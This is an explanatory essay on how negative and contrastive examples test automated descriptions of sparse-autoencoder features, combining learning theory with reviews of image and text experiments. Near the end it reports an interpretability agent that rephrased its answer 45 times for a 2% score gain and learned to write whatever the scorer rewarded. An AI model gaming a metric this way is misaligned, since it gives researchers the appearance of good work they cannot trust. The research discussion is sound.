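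Researchers who know how common near and random negatives are can combine the two into an estimate of corpus precision. For the "stop" feature, they could test D3 on 100 of the 4,800 non-activating contexts with "stop" and 100 of the 307,500 without it. D3 would wrongly cover about six of the first group and none of the second. Six out of 100 scales to about 290 of the 4,800 contexts, which gives an estimated precision of 41%, close to the true 40%. Finding this error with random negatives alone would require a far larger sample.

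The main difficulty is that the scorer can make mistakes. Each mistake in the second group represents 3,075 contexts, so a single one would reduce the estimated precision of D2 from 100% to 6%. Such mistakes are avoidable here because a computer can easily check "contains 'stop'". For a description such as "themes of persistence", a language model has to judge every text, and even a 1% rate of false positives would far outnumber the few contexts that activate a rare feature. The researcher would have to recheck each text the scorer accepted, preferably by a more reliable method, before attributing the errors to the description.

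## What negative and contrastive examples add in theory

Near negatives can lower the score of a finished description, but if the describer has them from the start, even one can also rule out several broad descriptions that no number of positive examples could.

### Three tests of the "stop" feature

Once the describer has seen "won't stop", four descriptions of the "stop" feature remain: D2 (after "don't" or "won't"), D3 (after any negated auxiliary), D4 (any "stop") and D5 (any text). Suppose a researcher tests the feature on three more contexts and finds it inactive on all of them.

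| Negative example | Descriptions it rules out | Descriptions left if it is the only negative |
|---|---|---|
| "The cat sat" | D5 | D2, D3, D4 |
| "The bus stop" | D4, D5 | D2, D3 |
| "I can't stop" | D3, D4, D5 | D2 |

A negative example rules out every description that covers it. "I can't stop" is so similar to the positives that all three overly broad descriptions cover it, so it rules them all out and the other two tests add nothing. Most random negatives are much less similar to the positives, like "The cat sat".

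### What a test is worth

The researcher doesn't know a test's result in advance, so the test's value depends on how it splits the remaining descriptions into those that cover the context and those that don't. If the feature had activated on "I can't stop", the test would have ruled out only D2. A test can help only if it uses a distinguishing input, meaning one for which the descriptions' predictions differ. Another "won't stop" context wouldn't qualify, because all four descriptions give the same prediction for it.

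Let p be the probability, given what the describer knows so far, that the feature activates on the test context. The expected information from the test is

I = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is highest, at one bit, when p is 1/2, and is zero when the describer is already certain of the result. The table gives the value of the three tests, first with D2 to D5 equally likely, then after using the size principle to update on one random positive that contains "won't stop".

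| Test | All four equally likely | After one random positive |
|---|---:|---:|
| "The cat sat" | 0.81 bits | 0.006 bits |
| "The bus stop" | 1.00 bits | 0.19 bits |
| "I can't stop" | 0.81 bits | 0.89 bits |

If the four descriptions are equally likely, "The bus stop" is the best test because it splits them evenly. But a single random positive already makes D4 and D5 improbable. Most of the remaining doubt is between D2 and D3, and only "I can't stop" can separate them.

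After ten random positives, even that test provides only 0.0015 bits, because the describer is already almost sure of D2. This confidence depends on the positives being a random sample. If the positives might instead be the strongest activations, the test provides much more information than the formula gives, and it takes only one run of the model.

Telling k descriptions apart with yes-or-no tests takes at least log₂ k tests in the worst case, because t tests have at most 2ᵗ patterns of answers. If k is larger than 2ᵗ, two descriptions must predict the same pattern, so the tests can't separate them. Four descriptions, for example, need two tests. The researcher could start with "The bus stop", then try "I can't stop" if the feature was inactive, or "The cat sat" if it was active.

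For the roughly 10⁸⁰ English phrases of at most 20 words, the minimum is 266 tests. Reaching it requires each test to split the remaining phrases almost evenly. When descriptions are nested, the researcher can always do this by testing a context that about half of the remaining ones cover. In other classes of descriptions, every available test may rule out just one.

### Near misses

Patrick Winston's MIT thesis, *Learning structural descriptions from examples* (1970), is an early source on learning from negative examples that closely resemble positive ones, which he called *near misses*. In a recorded lecture, *Learning* (2010), he showed how his program used them to learn what an arch is.

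The teacher starts with an arch made of two upright blocks and a third block on top. The program records the relations between the blocks, but it can't determine which ones matter. The teacher then presents a near miss, in which the same blocks appear but the top one no longer rests on the others, and labels it as not an arch. Support is the only difference, so the program changes "supports" to "must support". In the next near miss the uprights touch, and the program adds "must not touch".

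Positive examples then make the description more general. After the program is shown arches with white, red and blue tops, it stops restricting the top's colour, provided that these are the only colours in its world. After it is shown an arch with a wedge on top, it allows the top to be a brick or a wedge, but not just any object. Winston emphasised that the program learns something definite from each example.

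A near miss is informative because only one difference can explain the change of label. In a version space, suppose H consists of conjunctions, S is "'stop' after a negated auxiliary", and G is "any text". The negative example "The bus stop" lacks only the negated auxiliary, so the learner has to add that condition to G. The negative example "The cat sat" lacks both conditions, so G splits into two alternatives, "'stop'" and "any word after a negated auxiliary". A negative that differs from S in ten ways could leave ten alternatives.

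Whether two examples differ in one way or several depends on how the learner represents them. "Won't stop" and "can't stop" differ in one word, but changing that word alters both the spelling and the meaning, from refusal to inability. The near miss shows that the change matters, but not whether the spelling or the meaning matters. If H also included "'stop' after a negated auxiliary that expresses refusal or prohibition", the researcher would need another test, such as "you mustn't stop".

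### Membership and equivalence queries

Winston's teacher knew what an arch was. Nobody knows the correct description of a feature beforehand, so the learner has to choose its own examples. Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, studied several kinds of question that such a learner might ask. Two are especially relevant to features:

- **Membership query.** The learner picks an input and asks whether it belongs to the target.
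- **Equivalence query.** The learner proposes a description and asks whether it is exactly right. If not, it receives a counterexample, which is an input that belongs to the description or the target but not both.

Running the model on a context answers a membership query. An equivalence query is harder to answer, since it concerns every possible input.

A learner that can make both kinds of query can efficiently identify any regular language, although positive examples alone can't identify this class even with unlimited time. Angluin published the algorithm, L\*, in 1987. Its running time grows polynomially with the number of states in the smallest machine that recognises the language and the length of the longest counterexample. Fisman notes in *Inferring Regular Languages and ω-Languages* that L\* has since found many uses, including in the design and verification of systems.

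L\* groups beginnings that behave alike. It adds the same endings to different beginnings and makes a membership query about each result. For the "stop" feature, "I don't" and "I won't" both lead to activation when followed by "stop", so L\* can put them in one group. "I can't" doesn't, so it belongs in another. Once the groups are consistent, L\* proposes a machine based on them and uses any counterexample to find a group to split.

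The machine for D2 needs only three states: the pattern has already appeared, the last word was "don't" or "won't", or neither. The standard algorithm tries every word after every state. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, that means running the model on at least 150,000 short contexts, about half as many as in the invented corpus. This is a lot for one feature, but feasible.

Queries also help with features that have several meanings. Suppose a feature activates on months and on "stop" after a negation, and the describer records ten attributes of each word. Angluin adapted Valiant's method to learn such descriptions, provided that they don't use "not":

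1. Start with a description that covers nothing. An equivalence query returns a positive example, such as "stop" after a negation, inside quotation marks and in a question.
2. Remove one attribute at a time and make a membership query. Without the quotation marks or the question, the feature still activates, so drop those attributes. Without "stop" or the negation it doesn't, so keep those.
3. Add "'stop' after a negation" to the description and make another equivalence query. The next counterexample is a month, which leads to the second meaning in the same way.

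For m meanings and n attributes, the method needs at most m + 1 equivalence queries and mn membership queries. Here that is at most 3 equivalence queries and 20 membership queries. Servedio's bound for learning the same feature from random positive examples alone was about 5,600 examples.

However, membership queries are a poor way to find a rare positive. Suppose a feature activates on exactly one string of n binary symbols. Each "no" answer rules out only one string, so the learner may need 2ⁿ − 1 queries. For n = 20 this is 1,048,575, compared with an information-theoretic minimum of 20. A single positive example would identify the string immediately. L\* can learn such a language quickly only because the first counterexample provides that positive example.

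Exceptions pose a similar problem. If the correct description is "any 'stop' except in c", where c is one of 5,000 contexts, finding c can take 4,999 membership queries. Positive examples don't locate it efficiently either. An equivalence query about "any 'stop'" would return c immediately. If c is in a corpus, a researcher can also find it by searching for contexts with "stop" where the feature is inactive. Corpus searches are therefore good for finding unexpected positives and negatives, which researchers can then study with chosen queries to work out which details matter.

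Angluin showed that random labelled examples can stand in for equivalence queries if the learner accepts a small error. In place of the i-th equivalence query, it tests its description on

(1/ε)(ln 1/δ + i ln 2)

random inputs, where ε is the error allowed and δ is the overall probability of failure. With both set to 0.05, the first three rounds take 74, 88 and 102 inputs. Random text would rarely include a relevant context for a rare feature. A better plan is to draw this many contexts from those the description covers, to check precision, and as many again from those that activate the feature, to check recall.

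### Teaching sets

A teacher who knows the correct description can teach it with far fewer examples. A *teaching set* for a description is a finite set of examples that leads the learner to it. When the teacher can use both positive and negative examples, a finite set that only the correct description fits is enough.

| Description to teach | Positive example | Negative example |
|---|---|---|
| D1: after "don't" | none needed | "won't stop" |
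| D2: after "don't" or "won't" | "won't stop" | "can't stop" |
| D3: after any negated auxiliary | "can't stop" | "bus stop" |
| D4: any "stop" | "bus stop" | "The cat sat" |
| D5: any text | "The cat sat" | none needed |

Two well-chosen examples are always enough to identify the right description in a nested set, even if the set contains a million descriptions. A learner that had to choose its own tests would need 20 for a set that size.

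If the teacher can use only positive examples, the learner can single out D2 only by following a suitable policy, such as preferring the narrowest description that fits. Mansouri, Pour and colleagues (2026) explain in *Query Feedback and Teaching for Stable and Certifiable Language Generation* that tell-tale sets then act as positive-only teaching sets. In the "stop" example, the negative example makes such an assumption about the learner unnecessary.

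Negatives make some descriptions much easier to teach but don't help with others. Mansouri and colleagues consider a class that contains the set of all binary strings and, for each string shorter than ℓ symbols, the set of all strings except that one. A tell-tale set for "all strings" must contain every one of those shorter strings, so it needs at least

2^ℓ − 1

examples, which is 1,023 for ℓ = 10. Allowing negatives doesn't reduce this, because "all strings" has none. But a single negative is enough to teach any of the descriptions with an exception. Similarly, one negative identifies "any 'stop' except in c", but no negative can rule out the possible exceptions to "any 'stop'".

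The paper is mainly about generation, where the learner has to produce new members of the target. Mansouri and colleagues also require the learner to eventually be able to *certify* its output, meaning that its evidence guarantees that every item in the output set is correct. From positive examples alone, this is possible exactly when every target contains a finite set of examples for which all the descriptions that fit them have infinitely many inputs in common. If the learner can also make membership queries, this finite set may include negative examples.

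The difference matters for the class of all sets that contain every whole number but one. After any finite number of positives, any number the learner hasn't seen could be the missing one, so the learner can't certify any of them. With queries, it can try the numbers in order until it finds the missing one, and then certify all the others. But queries don't make certification possible for every class. Mansouri and colleagues construct a class that a learner can identify in the limit from positives alone, but for which no learner can certify its output even with queries.

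### Detecting hallucinations

Negative examples make a similar difference when the problem is detecting whether a language model can produce incorrect statements. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) defines K as the set of correct statements and G as the set of statements a model can produce. A detector reads correct statements one at a time and can check whether any given statement is in G. It must eventually settle on the right answer to whether every statement in G is also in K.

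If we replace K with the activating set and G with the inputs that a description covers, the question becomes whether the description has perfect precision.

Karbasi and colleagues proved that the detector can succeed with correct statements alone exactly when the class of possible sets K is identifiable in the limit. Identifiability is sufficient because a learner that has identified K can compare G with it, checking more statements at each step. To prove that it is also necessary, they run the detector on each candidate for K as if the candidate were the model's output. The positive examples eventually rule out candidates that miss part of K, and the detector rejects those that extend beyond it. The learner guesses the first candidate that passes both checks. Recognising that a description is too broad is therefore as hard in principle, with only positive examples, as finding the correct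 one.

With both positive and negative labelled examples, a simple detector works for every countable class, even without being told what the class is. It reports a hallucination as soon as the model can produce a statement labelled false, and reports none until then. The equivalent for a feature is to reject a description once it covers a context where the feature is inactive.

Karbasi and colleagues take this as theoretical support for training language models on human feedback. The support is fairly weak, because their detector eventually receives a label for every possible statement, whereas people can label only a tiny fraction. They leave open how many negative examples a reliable detector would need. Assuming that every case gets a label is more realistic for features, since a researcher can get a label for any context by running the model.

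### Pairs that don't show which member is positive

A contrastive pair combines a positive example with a similar negative one. Li and colleagues study a learner that receives pairs containing one positive and one negative input, but never finds out which is which. The two inputs need not be similar. Such data can arise when someone sorting items into two groups says only that two of them belong in different groups. The pairs must eventually include every positive example, but not necessarily every negative one.

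If all the pairs are correct, a learner can identify fewer classes from them than from positive examples alone. Suppose there are two candidates, "'stop' after 'don't'" and "'stop' after 'can't'". One positive example would decide between them. But the pair "don't stop" and "can't stop" fits both candidates, which disagree only about which member is positive, so the learner couldn't choose between them however many such pairs it saw.

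Li and colleagues prove that correct pairs identify a class exactly when positive examples do and the class meets one further condition. The condition is that any two descriptions in the class must overlap and together cover every possible input, unless one contains the other. The result excludes descriptions that cover everything or nothing, because no valid pair exists for them. Descriptions of features will rarely meet this condition. For instance, "months" and "'stop' after a negation" leave most text uncovered.

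The nested descriptions D1 to D4 do pass, but a pair such as "won't stop" and "The cat sat" fits D2, D3 and D4, so the learner still has to prefer the narrowest. A pair helps exclude a broad description only if its negative is close enough to the positive that the description covers both.

Pairs can do better than positive examples alone when some of the data are wrong. Suppose we consider only contexts that contain "stop", treat them as an infinite set, and have a feature that activates on all of them except one, the "hole". If a stream of positive examples may include one mistake, it could list every context, including the hole. The stream could be the same wherever the hole was, so no learner could find the hole from it.

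With pairs, every correct observation must include the hole, because it is the only negative. The learner can therefore count how many pairs each context is missing from and choose the one with the lowest count. Li and colleagues give an example in which the inputs are numbers, the hole is 3, and the first six pairs are

{3, 0}, {3, 1}, {0, 4}, {3, 2}, {3, 4}, {3, 5}

The third pair is wrong. The number 3 is missing from only that pair, while 0 and 4 are each missing from four pairs, and 1, 2 and 5 are each missing from five. As more pairs arrive, the count for 3 stays at one if there are no more mistakes, and every other count keeps growing. The method works for any finite number of wrong pairs, and the learner doesn't need to know how many there are.

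This advantage doesn't extend to every class. For any fixed number of errors, a learner can identify some classes only from pairs and others only from positive examples. If the number of wrong pairs can grow without limit, however slowly, an adversary can make any two descriptions indistinguishable.

Feature probing gives the learner more information than this model assumes, because a measured activation shows which member of a pair is positive. Measuring "don't stop" and "can't stop" is enough to decide between the two candidates that unlabelled pairs could never separate. Li and colleagues distinguish their model from work on active learning in which the learner knows the label of each member, and probing a feature is much closer to that work. If every activating context eventually appears in a labelled pair, the positive members form a text, so the learner can identify at least every class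 that it could from positives alone.

Measurement also makes some mistakes easy to correct. For example, EleutherAI could have run the model on its supposed negatives to find any that were positive.

### What testing can't settle

Angluin's results assume that the learner can express the correct description. If the "stop" feature activates only inside quotation marks and all the examples so far have been quotations, a quoted "I can't stop" rules out every description except D2, even though D2 is too broad.

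Choosing tests that split the surviving descriptions doesn't protect against this, because none of the five descriptions mentions quotation marks. If the researcher happened to try "won't stop" without them, the feature would be inactive and no description in the class would fit all the results. Some tests should therefore vary details that none of the descriptions mention.

No finite number of tests can confirm a description that covers infinitely many inputs. D2 and "D2 except in some untested context" make the same predictions about every context the researcher has tried. Random tests can still show that such exceptions are probably rare. If the researcher randomly draws 300 of the contexts that D2 covers in a large corpus, and all of them activate the feature, the researcher can be 95% confident that D2's precision on that corpus is above 99%.

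Chosen inputs may also be unlike anything the model normally processes. Angluin noted that an expert might readily classify X-rays of possible tumours, but a learning program could struggle to generate realistic X-rays with the particular details to be tested. Text is easier to edit, and "I can't stop" is ordinary English, but deleting words or replacing them with padding can produce strings the model rarely or never saw in training. If the feature then turns off, the cause may be the unusual text rather than the detail the researcher meant to change. Several natural edits, such as "she can't stop" and "we can't stop now", would give a more reliable answer than one artificial string.

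## What contrastive probing has achieved in experiments

Researchers have obtained near negatives by retrieving similar inputs from a dataset, generating edited copies of positive examples, and building agents that write their own tests. Each approach has improved descriptions in some experiments, but the gains are less consistent than one might expect from the theory.

### Real and generated negatives for image features

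The most direct comparison comes from image models. In *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*, Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on such models and had GPT-4.1 label the features. They used computer-generated faces, microscope images of head and neck tumours, and satellite images. They always showed GPT-4.1 pictures that activated the feature, but varied the negatives shown with them. The negatives were random pictures with low activation, real pictures chosen to resemble the positives, or pictures from an image generator.

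GPT-4.1 then used each label to predict activation on up to 100 activating and 100 non-activating pictures. The table gives the average F1 score, in percent. Guessing would score about 50.

| Negatives shown with the positives | Faces | Histopathology | Satellite |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 62.0 | 67.8 | 67.3 |
| Random | 65.9 | 68.4 | 69.6 |
| Nearest real picture, by feature activations | 58.6 | 64.1 | 61.7 |
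| Nearest real picture, by representation | 59.7 | 63.4 | 61.8 |
| Generated | 67.2 | 60.5 | 65.2 |

Random negatives helped with faces and satellite images. They also led by 0.6 points in histopathology, but Meissen and colleagues estimate that only differences above 0.9 points are reliable there. Generated negatives were best for faces but worse than using no negatives on the other two datasets. The nearest real pictures, which should have made the best near negatives, were worse than using no negatives on all three.

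For faces, precision rose from 66% without negative examples to 71% with random ones and 73% with generated ones. We would expect this if labels written from positives alone were too broad. Recall also rose, from 64% to 68% and 69%, so breadth was not the only problem.

The advantage of generated negatives also depended on which model wrote the labels. When Qwen3-VL replaced GPT-4.1 for the faces, the scores were 52.9 with no negatives, 66.9 with random ones and 64.7 with generated ones. Qwen3-VL gained much more from negatives than GPT-4.1 did, but generated negatives gave it no advantage over random ones.

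These scores may understate the value of near negatives, because the non-activating test pictures were chosen at random and would rarely show that a label is slightly too broad.

### Removing glasses and removing open water

To generate a pair, Meissen and colleagues started from the image model's representation z of a real picture and moved it along the feature's direction v:

z* = z + (a* − a(z)) v / ‖v‖²

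Here a(z) is the current activation, measured along v, and a* is the target activation. They applied the formula once with a high target and once with a low one, then used a diffusion model to turn both representations into pictures. The formula changes the representation only along v, so the two pictures should differ only in what the feature detects.

Comparing a picture with glasses to one without makes sense because removing the glasses still leaves a face, and the person, pose and lighting can stay the same. If the feature activates on only one of the two pictures, the glasses are the obvious explanation.

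"Open water" has no such counterpart. If the sea fills a satellite image, removing it means putting fields, forest or a town in its place. The two pictures then differ in colour, texture and almost everything else, so the labeller can't tell whether the feature responds to water, to blue or to the absence of roads. Many of the tumour features had the same problem because they concerned a property of the whole picture, such as how densely packed the cells were.

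Text features probably vary in the same way. Changing "won't stop" to "can't stop" is a small edit, like removing a pair of glasses. But if a feature activates throughout legal contracts, no small edit will turn a contract into an otherwise identical text that isn't a legal document.

The image generator also introduces changes. Meissen and colleagues turned unedited representations of faces into pictures and fed these back into the image model. The new representations had an average cosine similarity of only 0.75 with the originals, where 1 would be a perfect match. The supposed negative in a generated pair may therefore still activate the feature, which could be checked by measuring the activation on the finished picture. The pair may also differ in unintended ways that this measurement would not detect.

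In a separate test, the researchers used 14 directions trained to detect known attributes of faces, such as beards and headphones. The correct names scored 88.2, labels written with generated negatives 87.5, and labels written with random negatives 85.2. Generated negatives therefore came close to the best possible result when the concepts were simple and removable. Some labels written with random negatives were still wrong. For example, the label for the dark hair direction described visible hair with no head covering.

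### A carton neuron labelled "cat"

FALCON, a method from 2023, was an early attempt to use retrieved negatives. According to *CoSy* (2024), FALCON crops the most activating pictures to the relevant regions, then uses CLIP, a model that represents pictures and text in the same space, to find matching concepts in a large collection of captions. It also extracts concepts from weakly activating pictures and removes these from the concepts it found for the most activating pictures.

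Deleting every shared concept can remove something the feature needs. If we contrasted "won't stop" with "can't stop", this method would delete "stop" and leave only "won't", although the feature requires both. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend and colleagues, 2026) raises a similar objection and adds that only about 20% of neurons met FALCON's criteria for being explainable. FALCON therefore concentrated on groups of neurons.

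Bouanani and colleagues studied single neurons and SAE features. For each picture that strongly activates a feature, they used CLIP to find the most similar picture among those with below-average activation. One example is a neuron that responds to cartons. Cats often sit in cartons in photographs, so a labeller given only positives may call it a "cat" neuron. Pictures of cats without cartons show that this label is wrong, because they activate the neuron less than average.

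They used these near negatives in two ways. They showed both sets of pictures to a vision-language model, which suggested labels for what was present only in the positives. They also subtracted the negatives when choosing among candidate labels. If φ(x) is CLIP's representation of a picture, scaled to length 1, then each positive picture x⁺ and its near negative x⁻ give

v = φ(x⁺) − γ ⟨φ(x⁺), φ(x⁻)⟩ φ(x⁻)

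The inner product in angle brackets measures how similar the pictures are, and γ sets how much of the shared part to remove, from none at 0 to all at 1. The method adds up the results over all pairs, giving more weight to stronger activations, and picks the label whose representation best matches the total.

For example, suppose that "carton" and "cat" are directions at right angles, and that a positive picture is 0.6 carton + 0.8 cat. Without subtraction, "cat" scores higher, by 0.8 to 0.6. If the near negative is pure cat and γ is 1, the subtraction removes the cat component and leaves 0.6 carton. Even with γ at 0.5, "carton" scores higher, by 0.6 to 0.4.

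The researchers tested 200 units in each of four image models, two of which were SAEs. For each chosen label, a diffusion model generated new pictures. The score was the unit's average activation on these pictures as a percentage of its highest activation on real ones. The table averages the published scores over the four models. The new method builds on SemanticLens, which uses only positive examples.

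| Candidate labels | SemanticLens | With full subtraction |
|---|---:|---:|
| Standard list of object names | 35.7 | 40.9 |
| Plus labels written from positives | 38.6 | 43.9 |
| Plus labels written from positives and near negatives | 39.6 | 45.0 |

Subtraction added about five points whichever list the method used. Near negatives helped much less when the model used them to write labels, adding about one point over positives alone. The new method also weights the pictures differently from SemanticLens, but when the researchers varied only the subtraction strength, γ, on two of the models, stronger subtraction generally raised the score.

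This score measures whether a label leads to pictures that activate the unit, but it gives little information about recall. Bouanani and colleagues also measured how well each label predicted activations across ordinary pictures. On that test, with the standard list, subtraction raised the average correlation only from 23.3% to 24.2%. A method that fits the whole range of activations, without near negatives, reached 27.6%. Near negatives chosen to match the 30 strongest positives can't reveal weaker kinds of positive missing from those 30.

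### Near negatives that are too similar

Subtraction can also remove too much. One SAE feature responded to elephants, and its near negatives showed other animals in the same habitat. Subtracting them suppressed what elephants have in common with other animals, and the method chose "elephant tree", a plant. With γ at 0.5, it chose "African elephant".

The same problem affected a study of 64 features in a model for skin lesions, including melanoma. The average similarity between the positive and near-negative pictures was 0.96. If two representations of length 1 have this similarity, full subtraction leaves a vector of length √(1 − 0.96²), or 0.28. The part it removes may include much of what a doctor would recognise in the picture. With γ at 0.5, the remaining length is 0.56.

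No suitable image generator was available, so Bouanani and colleagues measured the correlation between each feature's activations and another model's scores for how well the label fitted each image. The table gives the average correlations in percent.

| Candidate labels | SemanticLens | Full subtraction | Half subtraction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Eight diagnoses | 18.3 | 12.2 | 16.7 |
| Plus labels written from positives | 16.0 | 18.1 | 21.6 |
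| Plus labels written from positives and near negatives | 20.0 | 21.6 | 25.3 |

Subtraction made the labels worse when they had to be chosen from only the eight diagnoses. Near negatives were more useful for writing new labels, perhaps because the model writing the labels could ignore an uninformative comparison. Half subtraction gave the highest score, but its lead over another positive-only method, which scored 22.9, could easily be chance because each average has a standard error of more than two points.

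One feature shows what near negatives can add. Several methods labeled it as close-up pictures taken with a particular technique, which its positives did share. But the near negatives were taken with the same technique, so the technique couldn't explain the difference in activation. Subtraction led to the label "longitudinal nail streaks" instead.

### Why retrieval helped in one study but not the other

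Meissen and colleagues also retrieved similar real pictures, but theirs did more harm than good. They used the formula above to shift each positive's representation to a low activation, then took the real picture closest to the result. They suggest that pairs of real pictures that differ in only one respect are rare.

Their retrieval rule may also have let in false negatives. As published, it picks the closest picture in the whole dataset without limiting that picture's activation, so the supposed negative could itself activate the feature. Bouanani and colleagues, by contrast, considered only pictures with below-average activation. A labeller given mislabelled examples may look for a difference that doesn't exist, which would explain why the unrestricted negatives gave worse results than using none. EleutherAI's test with similar features had much the same flaw.

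The datasets probably matter too. Bouanani and colleagues mostly used collections of everyday photographs, which contain plenty of cats without cartons. Two tumour samples that differ in only one respect may be much harder to find. But near negatives also improved the written labels for skin lesions, so a narrow dataset can't be the whole explanation.

The studies also measured different things. In a test based on newly drawn pictures, "spider web" scores higher than "spider" if webs activate the unit more strongly, even if the narrower label misses some positives. Those misses lower the F1 score. In their tests of the vision-language models, Bouanani and colleagues compared near negatives with no negatives. Some of the benefit might come from having any negatives at all, since random ones generally helped in the other study.

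Running both retrieval rules on the same features would settle much of this, especially if the researchers measured how strongly each retrieved picture activated those features. The current evidence supports using retrieved near negatives for everyday photographs, but it doesn't show that the method works everywhere.

### Agents that write their own tests

An agent can create useful negatives instead of relying on a dataset to contain them. Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, built an agent that reads a text feature's ten strongest examples, proposes four descriptions, and writes texts to test them. After measuring the activations, it accepts, rejects or revises each description, or tries another test. It can keep several descriptions if the feature has several meanings.

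One of SAGE's cases resembles the "stop" example. Neuronpedia's method described a feature in Qwen3-4B as responding to negative contractions with "n't". When SAGE tested the feature, it was inactive on "won't" and "don't" but activated on the ending of "can't", so SAGE narrowed the description to that word. Positive examples containing "can't" would also have fitted the original label.

Han and colleagues compared SAGE with Neuronpedia's method on 120 features from three models, using GPT-5 to write the descriptions for both. Texts written from SAGE's descriptions activated the feature more often, with a success rate of 0.59 against 0.30 on average. The average accuracy of predicting activations on existing text improved less, from 0.64 to 0.71 with SAGE. This fits the earlier finding that detection-style tests penalise overly broad descriptions too little. But the first measure may favour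 SAGE because it closely resembles the tests SAGE uses to revise its descriptions.

*From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents DAFI, a newer agent that writes both prompts that should activate the feature and similar "boundary" prompts that shouldn't. DAFI scores a description by the harmonic mean of the success rates on the two sets, so a description has to do well on both to score highly.

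For the "stop" feature, D3 would fail on the first set because, under D3, "can't stop" should activate the feature, but it doesn't. D1 would fail on the second because, under D1, "won't stop" should leave the feature inactive, but it doesn't. D2 would pass both. But if the feature also responded to month names, prompts about stopping would never reveal that.

Across 250 features, the success rate rose from 0.87 to 0.94 on the prompts that should activate the feature, and from 0.80 to 0.93 on the boundary prompts. In a separate comparison on 100 features, DAFI scored 91.4% and SAGE scored 78.3%. These figures are probably somewhat too high, because DAFI keeps the best of up to ten rounds, judged by the same scores that Liu and colleagues report. It also recalculates the activation threshold for each description, so a revised description may be tested on a slightly different activating set.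 A final test with new prompts and a fixed threshold would be more convincing.

DAFI can find positives that the original examples lacked. For one feature, Neuronpedia's 45 examples were mostly the English word "the". DAFI tried nearly all of the model's 256,000 tokens and found that the feature also activated on words such as the Italian "nella", meaning "in the". Another feature did not activate on any token tested alone, but it activated on 39 tokens when they followed "Despite", including "flawless". Near negatives would not have revealed this pattern, because finding it required a new positive in the right context.

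### Five candidates and one winner

*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) presents InterpAgent. For each candidate description of a feature, InterpAgent writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 matched controls that shouldn't. It then ranks the competing descriptions on seven measures, including detection, fuzzing and the difference in activation between the two sets of texts, and averages the ranks.

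The researchers started with a one-shot description and revised it up to four times. A revised description ranked first for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. These results are weaker evidence for revision than they look, because each original was ranked against up to four revisions. With four revisions, a random ranking would put one of them first 80% of the time.

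The full results show how often each candidate ranked first, in percent:

| Model and layer | Features | One-shot | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude 4 Sonnet, layer 17 | 60 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 21.7 | 21.7 | 23.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, layer 17 | 200 | 20.5 | 24.5 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 20.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, layer 13 | 100 | 21.0 | 27.0 | 18.0 | 21.0 | 13.0 |
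| GPT-4o mini, layer 17 | 100 | 34.0 | 6.0 | 18.0 | 19.0 | 23.0 |
| GPT-4o mini, layer 13 | 1,500 | 39.1 | 9.1 | 17.6 | 16.2 | 18.1 |
| Random ranking of five | | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |

With Claude, the original description won for 10 of 60 features, compared with 12 expected by chance. With Gemini, it won almost exactly as often as expected by chance. With GPT-4o mini, it won nearly twice as often as expected by chance, which suggests that many of the revisions made the description worse.

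The 80% benchmark isn't exact. Revisions of the same description tend to resemble one another, so they may all be better or all worse than the original. If all four revisions were identical, the benchmark would be 50%, because there would be only two distinct descriptions to compare. The benchmark would also be lower for any feature whose revision stopped early, so the published win rates aren't enough to tell whether revision helped. To find out, one could compare the original with only the final revision, using texts that the agent hadn't seen.

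Individual cases are more encouraging. One feature was originally labelled as knowledge about technology and troubleshooting, while the revisions correctly described it as responding to informal French. But even here the tests were noisy. Two revisions had nearly the same wording, both mentioning informal French in discussions of technology. The texts that should have activated the feature did so 1.39 standard deviations more strongly than the controls for one revision, but 0.72 standard deviations less strongly for the other. This difference probably reflects the particular texts the agent wrote more than the quality of the descriptions.

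### An agent that did no better than the standard method

In a LessWrong post, Parkhamchuk and Payne reported a fairer comparison, with a disappointing result. They first examined the labels that Delphi, EleutherAI's open-source pipeline, had written for 50 features in Gemma 2 2B, and judged 19 of them faulty. Seven were too broad or too narrow, seven described inputs when the feature was easier to understand by its effect on the output, two were factually wrong, and three were unclear or too long. They set the criteria and judged the labels themselves, so others might count differently.

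They then built an agent to avoid these faults. It could sample weaker activations, write negative examples and contrastive pairs, look for counterexamples, and strengthen the feature to see its effects. They also asked human experts to describe features using Neuronpedia's tools. The table gives the scores for the 27 features that all three described.

| Description written by | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average | Features won |
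|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% | 13 |
| Testing agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% | 13 |
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% | 1 |

Perhaps the agent wasn't very good. It lost track of useful findings during long investigations and sometimes replaced a correct description with a worse one. For one feature, it tested four theories, then rephrased its answer 45 times to gain 2% on the score. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and a more capable one might have made better use of the tools.

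But the scores may also penalise careful descriptions. For one feature, Delphi's description, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5% on detection. The human description covered "so far", "thus far" and "to date", and scored 59%. Any text that fits Delphi's description also fits the human one, so the human description can't have missed more positives. If the scorer had applied both correctly, a score that low would require about four fifths of the negative texts to contain "thus far" or "to date". That is very unlikely unless someone chose the negatives for those phrases, so the scorer probably misapplied the longer description.

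The embedding score supports the same conclusion. It compares numerical representations of the description and the text, without asking a language model to apply a rule, and the human descriptions scored only 1.6 points lower. But this measure might also miss real differences in quality.

The two explanations are connected. The agent could see its scores as it worked, so it learned to write whatever scored well. As Parkhamchuk and Payne improved its instructions, its descriptions became more like Delphi's. A simple script that tried several strategies and kept the highest-scoring description scored higher than both. The scoring problem therefore seems more fundamental, because a better agent might only get better at exploiting it. This doesn't mean the agent's descriptions were better than Delphi's, although Parkhamchuk and Payne found them shorter and more readable.

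They also suggest that the SAE itself may limit the scores, since many features had noisy weak activations that no short description could capture. The best scores fell from about 92% for features concentrated on one token to 77% for the most diffuse features. But longer, more qualified descriptions would also be harder for the scorer to apply, so we can't tell from this pattern which problem is responsible.

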